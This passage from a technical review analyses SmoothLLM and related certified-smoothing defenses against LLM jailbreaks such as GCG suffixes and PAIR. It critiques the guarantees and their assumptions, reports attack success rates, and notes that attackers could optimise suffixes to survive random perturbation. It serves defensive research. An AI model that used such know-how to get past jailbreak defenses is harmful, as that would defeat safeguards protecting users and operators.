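4. Return one answer, chosen at random from those whose label equals V.

Suppose an attacker sends a request for bomb-making instructions with a GCG suffix, and N is 10. In copies 3 and 8, the random changes miss the important parts of the suffix, and the model writes the instructions. It answers the other eight with apologies. The average label is 0.2, which is below 1/2, so V is 0 and the user gets one of the eight apologies. If the model had written instructions for six copies, the average would be 0.6, V would be 1, and the user would get one of the six harmful answers. A five-to-five tie counts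 as safe under the formula, although Robey and colleagues also allow a coin flip.

Voting helps only when most copies break the attack. If each of ten copies independently had a 30% chance of being jailbroken, six or more would be jailbroken about 5% of the time. At 70% per copy, that would happen about 85% of the time, so voting would do worse than using a single altered copy. Robey and colleagues use this kind of calculation to derive a guarantee, which depends on an assumption about when a suffix stops working.

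### Why a defense returns answers it has labeled harmful

SmoothLLM returns an answer when the vote V is 1, even if that answer is harmful, because its judge usually can't distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. Robey and colleagues mostly used the phrase list from Zou and colleagues' code, which labels an answer 1 if it contains none of a set of refusal phrases. A soup recipe gets a 1, and so do bomb instructions. On a harmless prompt, nearly all the copies get a 1, so V is 1 and the procedure returns an ordinary answer. If it refused whenever V was 1, it would refuse almost everything.

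With this judge, SmoothLLM refuses if at least half of the altered copies draw a refusal, and otherwise returns one of the other answers. The phrase list can't tell a jailbreak from a helpful answer, so it would be useless on a single answer to the original prompt. The altered copies make it useful by giving the model a chance to refuse.

The first version of the paper suggests abstaining when the vote detects an attack. An operator whose judge recognizes harmful content could also skip smoothing, have the judge check a single answer to the unaltered prompt, and withhold that answer if it is harmful. The vote therefore adds less as the judge improves.

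### The tilted vote

Altering a prompt also worsens the answers to harmless questions. A 2024 revision of the paper proposes a variant, TiltedSmoothLLM, to reduce this loss. It takes the same vote on altered copies, but if the vote is safe (V = 0), it answers the original prompt. It also raises the margin γ from 1/2 to (N − 1)/N. With N = 10 the margin is 0.9, so V is 1 only if the judge labels all ten answers as jailbreaks.

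Taken literally, this rule would let GCG through. In the example above, two of ten copies produced instructions. The average of 0.2 is below 0.9, so the vote is "safe", and the model receives the original prompt with its suffix intact and writes the instructions.

The reported results don't match that. Robey and colleagues tested the tilted version on JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of 100 harmful requests with a standardized judge. GCG's success rate on Vicuna was 58% with no defense, 1% with SmoothLLM and 0% with the tilted version. The literal rule would have left the rate close to 58%, so the experiment probably used a different one. One rule that would fit is to answer the original prompt only if none of the ten copies draws a refusal, and to refuse otherwise. Under the phrase-list judge, a margin of 0.9 separates exactly those two cases. This rule would stop most GCG prompts and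 leave most harmless ones undamaged. It would also refuse a harmless prompt whenever a single damaged copy drew a refusal, much like the one-flag rule in erase-and-check.

### Results against GCG

The main experiments covered Vicuna and Llama 2, both released in 2023, with AdvBench requests and a separate GCG suffix for each.

| Model | No defense | Two copies, swaps | More than six copies, swaps |
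|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98% | 13.9% | below 1% |
| Llama 2 | 51% | 3.1% | below 1% |

The two-copy result used q = 10%. Robey's doctoral dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), presents it as the robustness an operator can gain for one extra query. The gain is large partly because the attack succeeds only if both copies produce a jailbreak. If only one does, the average is 1/2, which is not above the margin.

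This result also bears on the disagreement about scattered replacements. If two copies together let through 13.9% of attacks on Vicuna, a single copy must let through at least that many. That is hard to reconcile with a caption that gives a figure below 1% for swaps at the same perturbation rate. Some of the 13.9% may be replies that express confusion about a garbled request, since these count as jailbreaks under the phrase list.

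Robey and colleagues also attacked five commercial models with suffixes optimized on Vicuna and reported success rates below 1% for all of them under SmoothLLM. The defense reduced success rates much more for some models than for others. Without it, the suffixes worked on 28.7% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 24.9% to PaLM 2, but on only 1.3% to Claude 1 and 1.6% to Claude 2. Suffixes optimized on Llama 2 worked on less than 1% of requests to either Claude model, even without the defense. Robey and colleagues also ran GCG against a stand-in for SmoothLLM, and the resulting attacks were no stronger than ordinary GCG attacks.

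On JailbreakBench, SmoothLLM with N = 10 and q = 5% let through an average of 0.75% of GCG attacks across Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model scores as improbable, let through 0.5%. With 100 requests per model, the difference is one prompt out of 400. GCG suffixes are gibberish, so a single check for gibberish catches them about as well as ten altered copies do. The case for using SmoothLLM instead of the filter has to rest on its performance against other attacks.

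### Harmless questions

Robey and colleagues used three question sets to measure nominal performance, meaning how well a defended model does on ordinary tasks. PIQA has everyday physics questions with two possible answers, OpenBookQA has school science questions with four, and ToxiGen has statements to classify as hateful or not. These are Llama 2's scores with 20 copies.

| Setting | PIQA | OpenBookQA | ToxiGen |
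|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 76.7% | 33.8% | 51.6% |
| q = 2%, patches | 72.6% | 31.6% | 50.5% |
| q = 2%, swaps | 69.2% | 32.2% | 49.9% |
| q = 5%, patches | 70.3% | 25.6% | 49.3% |
| q = 5%, swaps | 64.3% | 24.8% | 46.5% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% |

Compared with guessing rates, the losses at q = 5% seem more serious than the first version of the paper suggests. It describes them as not significant and calls the OpenBookQA and ToxiGen scores especially close to the undefended ones. On OpenBookQA, the undefended Llama 2 scored only nine points above chance, and at q = 5% it lost essentially all of that. With swaps on PIQA, it lost 12.4 of the 26.7 points that separated it from guessing. ToxiGen can't show much of a loss because the undefended model was barely better than chance.

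Patches lower PIQA accuracy less than swaps do, probably because they change consecutive characters. Eight swapped characters can corrupt eight words, while an eight-character patch corrupts one or two. Patches still work against GCG because the suffix makes up more than half of the prompt, so a random block usually overlaps it.

On PIQA, Llama 2's score with swaps at q = 5% rose from 55.1% with two copies to 64.3% with twenty. Robey and colleagues attribute this to a better estimate of the majority vote, but that vote concerns only the judge's label. The procedure then picks at random among the answers that match the majority label, regardless of which is correct. The OpenBookQA scores hardly changed with the number of copies.

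An operator needs both the attack success rate and the accuracy on ordinary questions at the same setting, and the tests measured both at N = 10 and q = 5%. At that setting, GCG succeeded on 1% of the JailbreakBench requests to Vicuna, while Vicuna's PIQA score fell from 77.4% to 66.1% with swaps and 68.7% with patches. The attack tests went up to q = 20%, but the question-answering tests stopped at 5%, so the two-copy setting from the GCG table, at q = 10%, has no matching accuracy score.

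Scores on multiple-choice questions are also weak evidence about longer answers. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025), which presents a rival defense, measured the perplexity of models on harmless tasks. Higher perplexity means less natural text. With SmoothLLM, perplexity rose by more than a third for all three models: from 6.8 to 9.2 for GPT-4, from 7.2 to 9.8 for the open model OLMo 2, and from 7.4 to 10.2 for Llama 3.

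### Tuning and the phrase list

The claim of attack success rates "below 1%" on seven models is based on a chart that shows the best setting for each model. Robey and colleagues tried five values of q (from 2% to 20%) and six values of N (from 5 to 10), then plotted the combination with the lowest rate. An operator has to choose one setting before knowing which prompts are attacks.

Picking the best of 30 results can also make a defense look better by chance. If a defense lets through 2% of attacks at every setting, any one setting has about a 13% chance of showing zero successes in a test of 100 attacked prompts. Across 30 independent tests, the chance that at least one shows zero is about 99%, and a chart of the best results would then show a perfect defense. The results for Vicuna and Llama 2 with more than six copies are more reliable because they are averages over five trials and the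 low rates recur across several numbers of copies.

The phrase-list judge also makes errors. At q = 20%, one request in the experiments reached Llama 2 as "Dev:|Bp n websiteVthVt allows users No chert on exaL". The judge scored puzzled replies to such prompts as jailbreaks, which makes SmoothLLM look worse than it is. This also explains why, with four copies or fewer, heavier changes sometimes raised the measured success rate of attacks. Robey and colleagues call the point where a prompt becomes unreadable the incoherency threshold and advise keeping q below it.

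The opposite error, mistaking a harmful answer for a refusal, makes the defense look better than it is. For commercial models, the list has about fifty entries, including "legally", "creativity" and "awesome coffee", and harmful instructions that contain any of them count as a refusal. The same list is used for the vote and for scoring the final answer, so when the defense returns a harmful answer as safe, the evaluation records it as safe too. The JailbreakBench results are more reassuring on this point because they use a standardized judge, and SmoothLLM still held GCG's success rate to 3% or less on every model.

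### From the first version to the journal

The 2023 paper presents SmoothLLM as the first algorithm to mitigate jailbreaks and as a general-purpose defense. Kumar and colleagues had released erase-and-check a month earlier, and the paper lists it as concurrent work. The paper's criticism is that erase-and-check needs more computation as prompts get longer, which is true for inserted blocks but not for suffixes. The paper also states that SmoothLLM's robustness does not conflict with nominal performance.

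In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Robey and colleagues call SmoothLLM simply "an algorithm". They replace the claim of attack success rates below one percentage point with "improved robustness" against four attacks: GCG; AmpleGCG, which trains a model to produce such suffixes; a random search for suffixes; and PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request. The abstract omits the earlier claims of provable guarantees and an exponential advantage in queries, and it describes the loss of ordinary performance as "small, though non-negligible". The first version already reported the OpenBookQA scores, and "small" understates how far they fell.

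### Re-tests on newer models

Other groups have measured attack success rates well above 1% against SmoothLLM, though in some tests it still did much better than no defense. *SecurityLingua* (2025) compared several defenses across a range of models and attacks. Without a defense, attacks succeeded 35% of the time on average. SmoothLLM reduced this to 7%, erase-and-check to 10% and a perplexity filter to 21%, so SmoothLLM does outperform the filter once the attacks go beyond GCG. However, random-search attacks often got past SmoothLLM, and it rejected about 4% of the queries in a test of ordinary use. *SecurityLingua* proposes a competing method, so its designers had little reason to overstate SmoothLLM's performance.

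SmoothLLM did less well in a broader test. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses, ran nine attacks on AdvBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-5-mini as the judge and people checking its decisions. With SmoothLLM in place, the attacks' success rates ranged from 0% to 60% and averaged 20%. Attacks written in fluent language can do better. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), an adaptive version of PAIR succeeded on 60% of requests to a defended Vicuna model. Pratap and colleagues found that SmoothLLM raised the success rate of fluent attacks on Microsoft's Phi-4 from 24% to 38%.

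Surprisingly, *SoK* found that SmoothLLM increased harmful answers when there was no attack. The test used XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, paired with harmful ones that resemble them. On the harmful questions, Llama 3.1 gave a harmful answer 2.5% of the time without a defense and 8% of the time with SmoothLLM. This is probably because random changes can garble the words that would have made the model refuse, while leaving enough of the question for it to answer. SmoothLLM relies on refusals surviving the changes better than the attack does. That was true for a GCG suffix, but a plain harmful question has no suffix to break, so the changes can only weaken the refusal. On the harmless questions, refusals rose only from 8% to 10%, compared with 46.8% under erase-and-check.

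## The SmoothLLM guarantee and the assumption it rests on

SmoothLLM's results against GCG come from experiments, but Robey and colleagues also derive a formula for how often the defense should work. For one attacked prompt P, the defense success probability is

DSP(P) = Pr[ JB(SmoothLLM(P)) = 0 ],

the chance that the judge labels the returned answer harmless. The prompt is fixed, so the only randomness comes from the altered copies. The proof needs nothing beyond elementary probability. Its result depends heavily on one number, k, which describes the attacker's suffix and which the operator can't look up.

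### What the formula assumes

The formula applies to a prompt [G; S], a request G followed by a suffix S that jailbreaks the model. Robey and colleagues call S k-unstable if, for any suffix S′ of the same length,

JB(LLM([G; S′])) = 0 if and only if S′ differs from S in at least k positions.

A 5-unstable suffix always works when up to four of its characters are changed and never works when five or more are. The SmoothLLM paper calls this a simplifying assumption and bases it on its finding that GCG suffixes are fragile.

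The "if and only if" combines two claims. Safety depends on the claim that k or more changes always break the attack. The other claim, that fewer than k changes never break it, is pessimistic and makes the result an exact probability instead of a lower bound.

Read literally, the safety claim is very strong because it covers every string that differs from S in k or more places, including any other suffix that works on the same request. GCG picks its candidate swaps at random, so two runs on the same request will usually end with different suffixes. If both work, have the same length and differ in ten places, neither is 5-unstable. The proof needs only the weaker assumption that random changes break S.

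The second premise is that the N copies are independent. This one holds by construction if the operator draws fresh random changes for each copy and the attacker can't predict them. (An attacker who submits the prompt again gets new draws, which is a separate problem for the defense.)

The third premise is that the judge is right. The function JB appears in the vote, in the definition of k and in the DSP, so the formula guarantees only that this particular judge will label the answer 0. The same suffix can have a different k under a different judge, and a judge's errors can violate the definition of k. For example, the phrase list counted Llama 2's puzzled replies to scrambled prompts as jailbreaks. By its labels, more changes had turned a failed attack into a successful one, which can't happen with a k-unstable suffix.

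The proof also relies on an unstated assumption that damage to the request G has no effect. The definition keeps G intact and changes only the suffix, but SmoothLLM alters the whole prompt, and the proof replaces G with its altered version. Some damage probably helps the defender, because a model can't carry out a request it can't read. Damage can also weaken the model's refusal, as the *SoK* test on plain harmful questions suggests.

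### The chance that one copy defeats the attack

Let α be the chance that one altered copy of the prompt fails to jailbreak the model. For a k-unstable suffix, α is the chance that the random changes alter at least k of the suffix's characters.

The prompt has m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, and a swap alters M = ⌊qm⌋ positions chosen at random. The chance that exactly i of those positions fall in the suffix is

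Pr[i] = C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The numerator counts the ways to choose i positions from the suffix and the other M − i from the request, and the denominator counts all the ways to choose M positions from the prompt.

An altered position doesn't always hold a new character. SmoothLLM draws the replacement from an alphabet of v characters, so it draws the original one again with probability 1/v. If i suffix positions are altered, the chance that at least k of them really change is

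β(i) = Σₗ C(i, l) · (1 − 1/v)ˡ · (1/v)ⁱ⁻ˡ, for l = k to i.

Putting the two steps together gives

α = Σᵢ Pr[i] · β(i), for i = k to min(M, m_S).

In their 2024 revision, Robey and colleagues give the first factor of Pr[i] as C(M, i) instead of C(m_S, i). The slip comes from a lemma in the appendix, where they count the ways to choose i suffix positions from the M altered positions instead of from the suffix. Robey's dissertation repeats the slip, and Pratap and colleagues copied the formula into their 2026 audit.

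A small example shows that the corrected formula is right. If a prompt has three characters, the last two of which are the suffix, and one position is altered at random, the chance of hitting the suffix is 2/3. The corrected formula gives C(2, 1) · C(1, 0) / C(3, 1) = 2/3, while the printed one gives C(1, 1) · C(1, 0) / C(3, 1) = 1/3.

The error is much larger at realistic lengths. For an average Llama 2 prompt with q = 5%, the printed values of Pr[i] add up to about 0.002 over all possible i, instead of 1. Even for a very fragile suffix with k = 2, the printed formula gives an α of about 0.0004, which would mean SmoothLLM almost never works. Yet Robey and colleagues conclude from their chart that fairly low values of N and q are enough to guarantee success. Presumably they used the correct count in the calculation, and only the printed formula is wrong.

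### From one copy to a vote

SmoothLLM succeeds whenever at least half of the N copies fail to jailbreak the model. Each copy is like a flip of a biased coin that lands on the defender's side with probability α. The chance of at least N/2 such flips is

DSP = Σₜ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

Robey and colleagues plotted this for k = 2, 5 and 8, using the average lengths of their Llama 2 prompts, m = 168 characters, of which m_S = 96 are in the suffix. At q = 5%, a swap alters M = 8 characters. The corrected formula and the 100-character alphabet give the following results for every k from 2 to 8.

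| k | α, one copy | DSP, 10 copies | DSP, 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.987 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |
| 3 | 0.930 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |
| 4 | 0.774 | 0.988 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.514 | 0.656 | 0.635 |
| 6 | 0.242 | 0.069 | 0.011 |
| 7 | 0.070 | 0.0003 | below 0.0001 |
| 8 | 0.009 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

The guarantee is nearly certain at k = 4 and nearly useless at k = 6. On average, 4.6 of the 8 altered characters in each copy land in the suffix, so most copies break an attack that four changes can stop, but most fail to break one that needs six. The majority vote then makes the more common outcome nearly certain.

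More copies therefore help only when α is above one half. At k = 6, doubling N from 10 to 20 cuts the DSP from about 7% to 1%. At k = 5, α is just above one half, but the DSP still falls slightly because ties become rarer and SmoothLLM counts ties as safe. The DSP increases with N only when the suffix is fragile, although Robey and colleagues write that it increases with N and q.

Raising q is more useful. At q = 10%, a swap alters 16 characters of the same prompt, and the DSP for k = 8 with ten copies rises from nearly zero to 0.993. But at that rate, a suffix with k = 11 would lower it to about 0.05. Raising q also damages ordinary prompts. Robey and colleagues found that scores on an instruction-following benchmark fell roughly linearly as q rose.

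As a rule of thumb, the guarantee is strong when k is well below q · m_S, which is about how many altered characters land in the suffix, however long the request is. A short suffix is therefore harder to defend against than a long one with the same k. At q = 5%, about two characters of a 40-character suffix are altered in each copy, so an attack with k = 4 would usually survive.

If k is larger than M, no copy has enough changed characters to break the attack, so α is zero and SmoothLLM always fails. The formal proposition excludes this case by requiring k to be at most M. Pratap and colleagues point out that fluent jailbreaks belong to this case, because they have no separate suffix and don't depend on a few exact characters.

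### A property of an attack not yet seen

The operator sets q and N and can count the characters in each incoming prompt. The attacker chooses the suffix, so k and m_S depend on the attacker. The operator can measure k on past attacks, but the next attacker can use a different kind of suffix.

Randomized smoothing for images doesn't have this problem, because it measures votes on the image received and works out the worst possible attack from them. The SmoothLLM formula instead predicts the votes from an assumption about how the attack behaves, without using any measured votes. Pratap and colleagues describe the guarantee as including a lower bound computed from vote counts, as in Cohen and colleagues' method, but the proposition contains no such step.

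Erase-and-check and SmoothLLM also differ in which suffixes their guarantees cover. Erase-and-check's coverage depends only on a suffix's length, so anyone can tell whether a suffix is covered by counting its tokens. SmoothLLM's guarantee covers k-unstable suffixes, a property that depends on the model's responses to altered versions of each suffix. The only way to find out whether a suffix is k-unstable is to alter it and run the model, which is more or less what SmoothLLM does anyway, so its guarantee is nearly circular.

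The formula can still show an operator how N and q interact for a suffix that fails once a given number of its characters change. Robey and colleagues introduce it in a section on choosing those two settings. It gives no reason to expect that a new attack will be fragile.

### Allowing some attacks to survive

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether k-instability holds for real attacks. They used GCG and PAIR to attack the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna with 500 harmful requests. They then changed a growing number of characters in each attack, using swaps or patches, and recorded how often the attacks still succeeded.

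If every suffix were k-unstable for the same k, the success rate would drop to zero at k changes. Instead it fell quickly at first and then leveled off above zero. In every combination of model, attack and type of change, an exponential curve fitted the data well:

ASR(k) ≈ a · e^(−bk) + c.

For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, the fit was a = 0.292, b = 0.376 and c = 0.013. The fitted success rate is 15% after two changes, 4.4% after six and 2.0% after ten, and it levels off at 1.3%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra explain the curve's shape by supposing that a few characters in the suffix are critical. If each change hits a critical character with probability p, the chance that i changes all miss is (1 − p)ⁱ, which decays exponentially. The fitted b corresponds to a p of about 31%.

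Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore replace the old assumption with a weaker one. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if

Pr[ JB(LLM(Q)) = 1 | at least k suffix characters changed ] ≤ ε,

where Q is a random altered copy of the prompt. An attack may now survive k or more changes, as long as it does so no more than a share ε of the time. Because the probability is taken over SmoothLLM's own random changes, a second working suffix elsewhere no longer breaks the definition. It also uses the whole altered prompt, including the damaged request, so it closes the gap in the original proof.

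The derivation then follows the same two steps. A copy defeats the attack with probability at least 1 − ε if it alters k or more suffix positions. In the worst case, a copy that alters fewer never defeats it. This gives

α ≥ (1 − ε) · Σᵢ C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M), for i = k to min(M, m_S).

The binomial sum is unchanged and increases with α, so substituting this lower bound for α gives a lower bound on the DSP. The formula has the correct C(m_S, i) but omits β, the small correction for replacement characters that match the original, which makes the bound very slightly too high.

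By Kumarappan and Mehrotra's own analysis, the original guarantee is mostly too optimistic, although they call it "overly conservative". The certified DSP falls as ε rises, and the original assumption sets ε to zero, its most optimistic value.

### A worked case

Kumarappan and Mehrotra illustrate their method with an organization that wants a DSP of at least 95% for Llama 2 against attacks like GCG. It chooses ε = 0.05. The fitted curve for swaps drops below 5% at 5.49 changes, so k is 6. They assume a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and set q to 10%, which alters 24 characters per copy. They recommend ten copies as typically sufficient.

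On these numbers, at least six altered characters land in the suffix 97.8% of the time, so α is at least 0.93. Two copies would then give a DSP of 99.5%, and ten would give 99.998%. These figures look too good for an attack that survives 5% of the time because the calculation uses ε in a different sense from its definition. By definition, ε describes how often one suffix survives random changes, but the value used in the calculation comes from a curve fitted to an average over many attacks.

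An average of 5% could mean that every suffix still works on one altered copy in twenty, in which case a majority vote over ten copies stops nearly all of them. It could also mean that one suffix in twenty works on almost every copy and the rest never work. The vote then stops all but that one, so the defense's overall success rate stays at about 95% for any number of copies. Real attacks probably fall in between. The floor of the curve, c, is a reason to worry about the second case, because some attempts seem to succeed however much of the suffix has changed, though some of these may be errors by the judge.

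To tell the two cases apart, an operator would have to alter each suffix many times and estimate its ε separately. The worst of these values would matter more than the average, because an attacker who finds one suffix that still works after alteration can keep using it.

The fits also look unreliable when few characters are changed. With no characters changed, swaps and patches are the same experiment, but the swap curve starts at about 30% and the patch curve at about 21%. Robey and colleagues measured 51% for Llama 2. These differences may arise because the averages include many suffixes that never worked. If so, the curve underestimates the survival rate of the suffixes that did work, which are the ones an attacker would use.

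The method gives a much less reassuring result for patches. The patch curve has a = 0.165, b = 0.112 and c = 0.043, so the attack success rate falls to 5% only after 28 character changes. Each copy in the worked case changes 24 characters, so the bound doesn't apply at ε = 0.05. Kumarappan and Mehrotra use ε = 0.10 in their patch example, which lowers k to 10.

They also offer a tighter version of the bound, which uses the fitted curve to estimate the chance that fewer than k changes break an attack, instead of assuming that chance is zero. In the worked case, this raises α from 0.93 to 0.95. The new value is a reasonable estimate but no longer a strict lower bound, since a curve fitted to averages can be wrong for any particular suffix.

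### What the repair still assumes

The probabilistic version fixes the least realistic part of the original premise, but the operator still has to know something about the attack in advance. The operator must now estimate two unknowns, k and ε, from past attacks on a particular model. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that practitioners would need to refit the curve for each threat they want to cover. They also acknowledge that they tested only 7-billion-parameter models, that the fitted values may not carry over to other attacks or models, and that the method treats the effects of individual changes as roughly independent.

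The results for PAIR show how much the guarantee can depend on ε. As more characters are changed, PAIR's success rate falls more slowly than GCG's and levels off at a higher value. PAIR rewrites the whole request, so there is no separate suffix to count. If the entire prompt carries the attack, m_S equals m, every altered character counts toward k, and the bound reduces to α ≥ 1 − ε whenever M is at least k. The combinatorial term then contributes nothing, and the guarantee comes from applying the vote to the measured survival rate.

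The threat model is also narrow. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker doesn't know the random seeds and can't adjust the suffix to the N copies while SmoothLLM is processing them. These assumptions are reasonable for a service that keeps its randomness private. But the attacks they measured were not designed to survive random changes, and the threat model allows attacks that are. An attacker could search for suffixes with a high k or a high ε before sending anything, and the values fitted to ordinary GCG suffixes would then be a poor guide to how those suffixes behave.

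## Certificates computed from measured votes

Smoothing can certify text from measured votes, as it does images, without the guess about the attacker's suffix that Kumarappan and Mehrotra's bound requires. This works if the random alteration often turns two similar texts into identical copies, because the model's vote on such a copy is the same whichever text it came from.

Researchers first applied this idea to text classifiers, such as those that label reviews positive or negative. SAFER, by Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), replaces words with random synonyms. If "buy" and "purchase" have the same list of synonyms, a random word from that list doesn't reveal which of the two the attacker typed, so swapping them can't change the vote. If the lists overlap only in part, the swap can change the vote by a limited amount. The certificate covers only attackers who swap words for listed synonyms, so it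 doesn't cover GCG, which picks whatever tokens make the attack succeed.

### The masking certificate

RanMASK, by Zeng and colleagues, defends against an attacker who can replace words with anything. It replaces random words with a mask symbol and takes a vote over many masked copies. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to Levine and Feizi (2020), who removed random pixels from images and proved a bound on how much the vote can change.

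The proof uses only counting. Each copy of an n-token text keeps k tokens chosen at random and masks the rest, and the classifier labels the result. Let p be the share of all possible copies that the classifier labels A. An attacker then replaces up to r tokens anywhere in the text.

Now compare the original and the attacked text under the same mask. If the mask hides every replaced token, the two copies are identical and get the same label. There are C(n, k) ways to choose the visible tokens, and C(n − r, k) of them avoid all r replaced tokens. At worst, every other copy switches away from A, so A's share falls by at most

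Δ = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).

With two labels, A still wins if p − Δ is above one half. With more labels, A's lead over the runner-up must exceed 2Δ, because each switched copy can move a vote from A to the runner-up.

Suppose the text has 40 tokens and each copy keeps 4. There are 91,390 possible copies, and 66,045 of them contain none of any three given tokens. Replacing three tokens can therefore change the vote share by at most 1 − 66,045/91,390, or about 0.277.

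| Replaced tokens (n = 40, k = 4) | Largest shift Δ | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.277 | 0.777 |
| 5 | 0.427 | 0.927 |
| 6 | 0.493 | 0.993 |
| 7 | 0.552 | impossible |
| 20 | 0.947 | impossible |

The bound holds for any attack and any classifier. No tighter bound is possible without assumptions about them, because a classifier with a hidden trigger might change its answer whenever its input contains one of the attacker's tokens, and the shift would then be exactly Δ.

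Under this formula, a method that keeps half or more of the tokens can't certify even one replacement, because the replaced token is visible in a share k/n of the copies. No choice of k can certify against an attacker who controls half or more of the tokens, since even copies that show only one token show one of the attacker's at least half the time. A 20-token GCG suffix makes up more than half of the average attacked AdvBench prompt, so no majority vote over masked copies can certify against it. Erase-and-check avoids this limit because it needs only one clean text rather than a majority.

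With the same sampling bounds as for images, ten unanimous copies give no certificate here, a hundred certify robustness to five replaced tokens, and a thousand to six, which is the maximum. Sampling more copies cannot increase this radius, as it can for Gaussian noise.

The harder problem is getting near-unanimous votes from copies that show 4 of 40 tokens. A news article about football still looks like sports when most of it is missing, but a harmful request may depend on one word that most copies will hide.

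### Deletion and edit distance

Masking leaves the length of the text unchanged, so its certificate doesn't cover an attacker who inserts or removes words. RS-Del, by Huang and colleagues (2023), deletes random tokens instead. When the deletions remove every inserted word, the remaining text is one that the original could also have produced, so the certificate can cover insertions.

Suppose the method deletes each token independently with probability λ, and a share p of the copies get label A. The following bounds come from the fixed-rate case of the analysis in *AdaptDel*. The last column gives the largest number of edits each bound certifies when λ is 0.9 and p is 0.95.

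| The attacker's r edits | A's share is still at least | Edits certified |
|---|---|---|
| Replace r tokens | p − (1 − λʳ) | 5 |
| Insert r tokens | p · λʳ | 6 |
| Remove r tokens | 1 − (1 − p)/λʳ | 21 |

The insertion bound is the easiest to check. With probability λʳ, a copy of the attacked text has lost all r inserted tokens and is then an ordinary copy of the original, which gets label A with probability p. Removing tokens helps the attacker less because the method deletes most of them anyway. An edit-distance certificate must cover any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions, so the worst case limits it to five edits in this example.

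A jailbreak suffix is an insertion, so the second row applies to a safety filter. Certifying 20 inserted tokens requires λ²⁰ to be above one half, so the deletion rate λ must be at least 96.6%. At that rate, 57% of the copies of a 16-token request are empty, so the vote depends on how the filter labels an empty prompt. If it labels the empty prompt harmful, it will also reject harmless requests of the same length.

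### Adjusting the deletion rate to the text

Long texts can lose a larger share of their words than short ones before a classifier fails. RS-Del and its 2024 successor for text classification, CERT-ED, nevertheless use one rate for all texts. AdaptDel raises the rate with length:

λ(x) = max( λ_min, 1 − K/|x| ),

where |x| is the number of tokens and K is a constant that its designers set so that a text of average length gets the old fixed rate. If that rate is 90% and the average length is 200 tokens, K is 20. A 1,000-token text then loses 98% of its tokens, which still leaves about 20 for the classifier to read. At 90% even a unanimous vote certifies at most 6 replaced tokens, but at 98% the limit is 34.

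The proof is harder than for a fixed rate because an attacker who changes the length also changes the deletion rate. The same shortened copy can then be more likely to come from the original than from the attacked text, so the votes no longer have equal weight. The proof assumes the worst case, where the copies labeled A lose the most weight. Finding that case is a knapsack problem, which means choosing items with given weights and values to reach a required total, and a simple greedy rule solves it. The certification procedure then checks every combination of insertions, removals and replacements that adds up to r edits, and increases r until some combination could overturn the vote.

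The experiments used RoBERTa, a language model often adapted for classification, on Yelp and IMDB reviews, spam emails and unreliable news, with 4,000 copies for each certificate. AdaptDel's average certified radius was more than 50% larger than those of CERT-ED and RanMASK, while its ordinary accuracy was zero to two points lower. AdaptDel+, which tunes the deletion rate separately for each range of lengths, did even better at large radii.

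The paper's main claim is that the median number of texts a certificate covers grows by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each extra edit multiplies that number by roughly the vocabulary size times the number of positions, or about ten million for a text of a few hundred tokens, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to perhaps five more edits. That is a real improvement for a spam filter, but the experiments included no harmful prompts, and most requests to a chatbot are too short for AdaptDel's higher deletion rates to apply.

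### Filling the gaps with synonyms

Masked text is unusual input for a language model, so SelfDenoise, a 2023 method, uses a language model to fill in the masked words. CluCERT aims for the same benefit with less computation. It first uses a language model to pick out the most important words and drops the rest. It then makes 1,000 copies with random words replaced by synonyms, groups the copies by meaning, and counts the votes in only the largest group. Wang and colleagues report that this was about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise.

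They tested the method on ChatGPT-3.5 at 95% confidence, using 2,000 examples each from SST-2 (sentences labeled by sentiment), AG News (news items sorted by topic), and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

| Average certified radius, in words | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT's gain over RanMASK is less than one word on every dataset. Wang and colleagues attribute the small radii on SST-2 to short sentences that depend on a few emotional words. Most harmful requests are also short and depend on a few words. They tested CluCERT against TextBugger and DeepWordBug, which alter words to mislead a classifier, and the attacks still succeeded between 27% and 41% of the time.

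The certificate behind these radii is weaker than RanMASK's. Wang and colleagues multiply Δ by a factor γ between 0 and 1 that represents how well the synonyms restore the meaning. Setting γ = 1 gives the masking bound. A smaller γ certifies more words, but it relies on an assumption about the model that counting masks can't justify.

Replacing words with synonyms also seems to break the step the whole proof depends on. Two copies are identical only if nothing in them depends on the hidden word, but a synonym does. If the attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", the copies will contain synonyms of "polite". The formal definition avoids this by filling gaps from the masked sentence alone, but the method as described looks up synonyms of the words it replaces.

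The other two steps cause similar problems. The certificate counts changes to the shortened text, but changing one word in the original could lead the language model to select different important words. An attacker could also change which group of copies is the largest. Theorem 2 in the paper assumes that grouping raises the leading label's share by some amount ε and concludes that the certified radius must grow. But the radius is a whole number of words, so a small increase in the share will often leave it unchanged.

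### From labels to refusals

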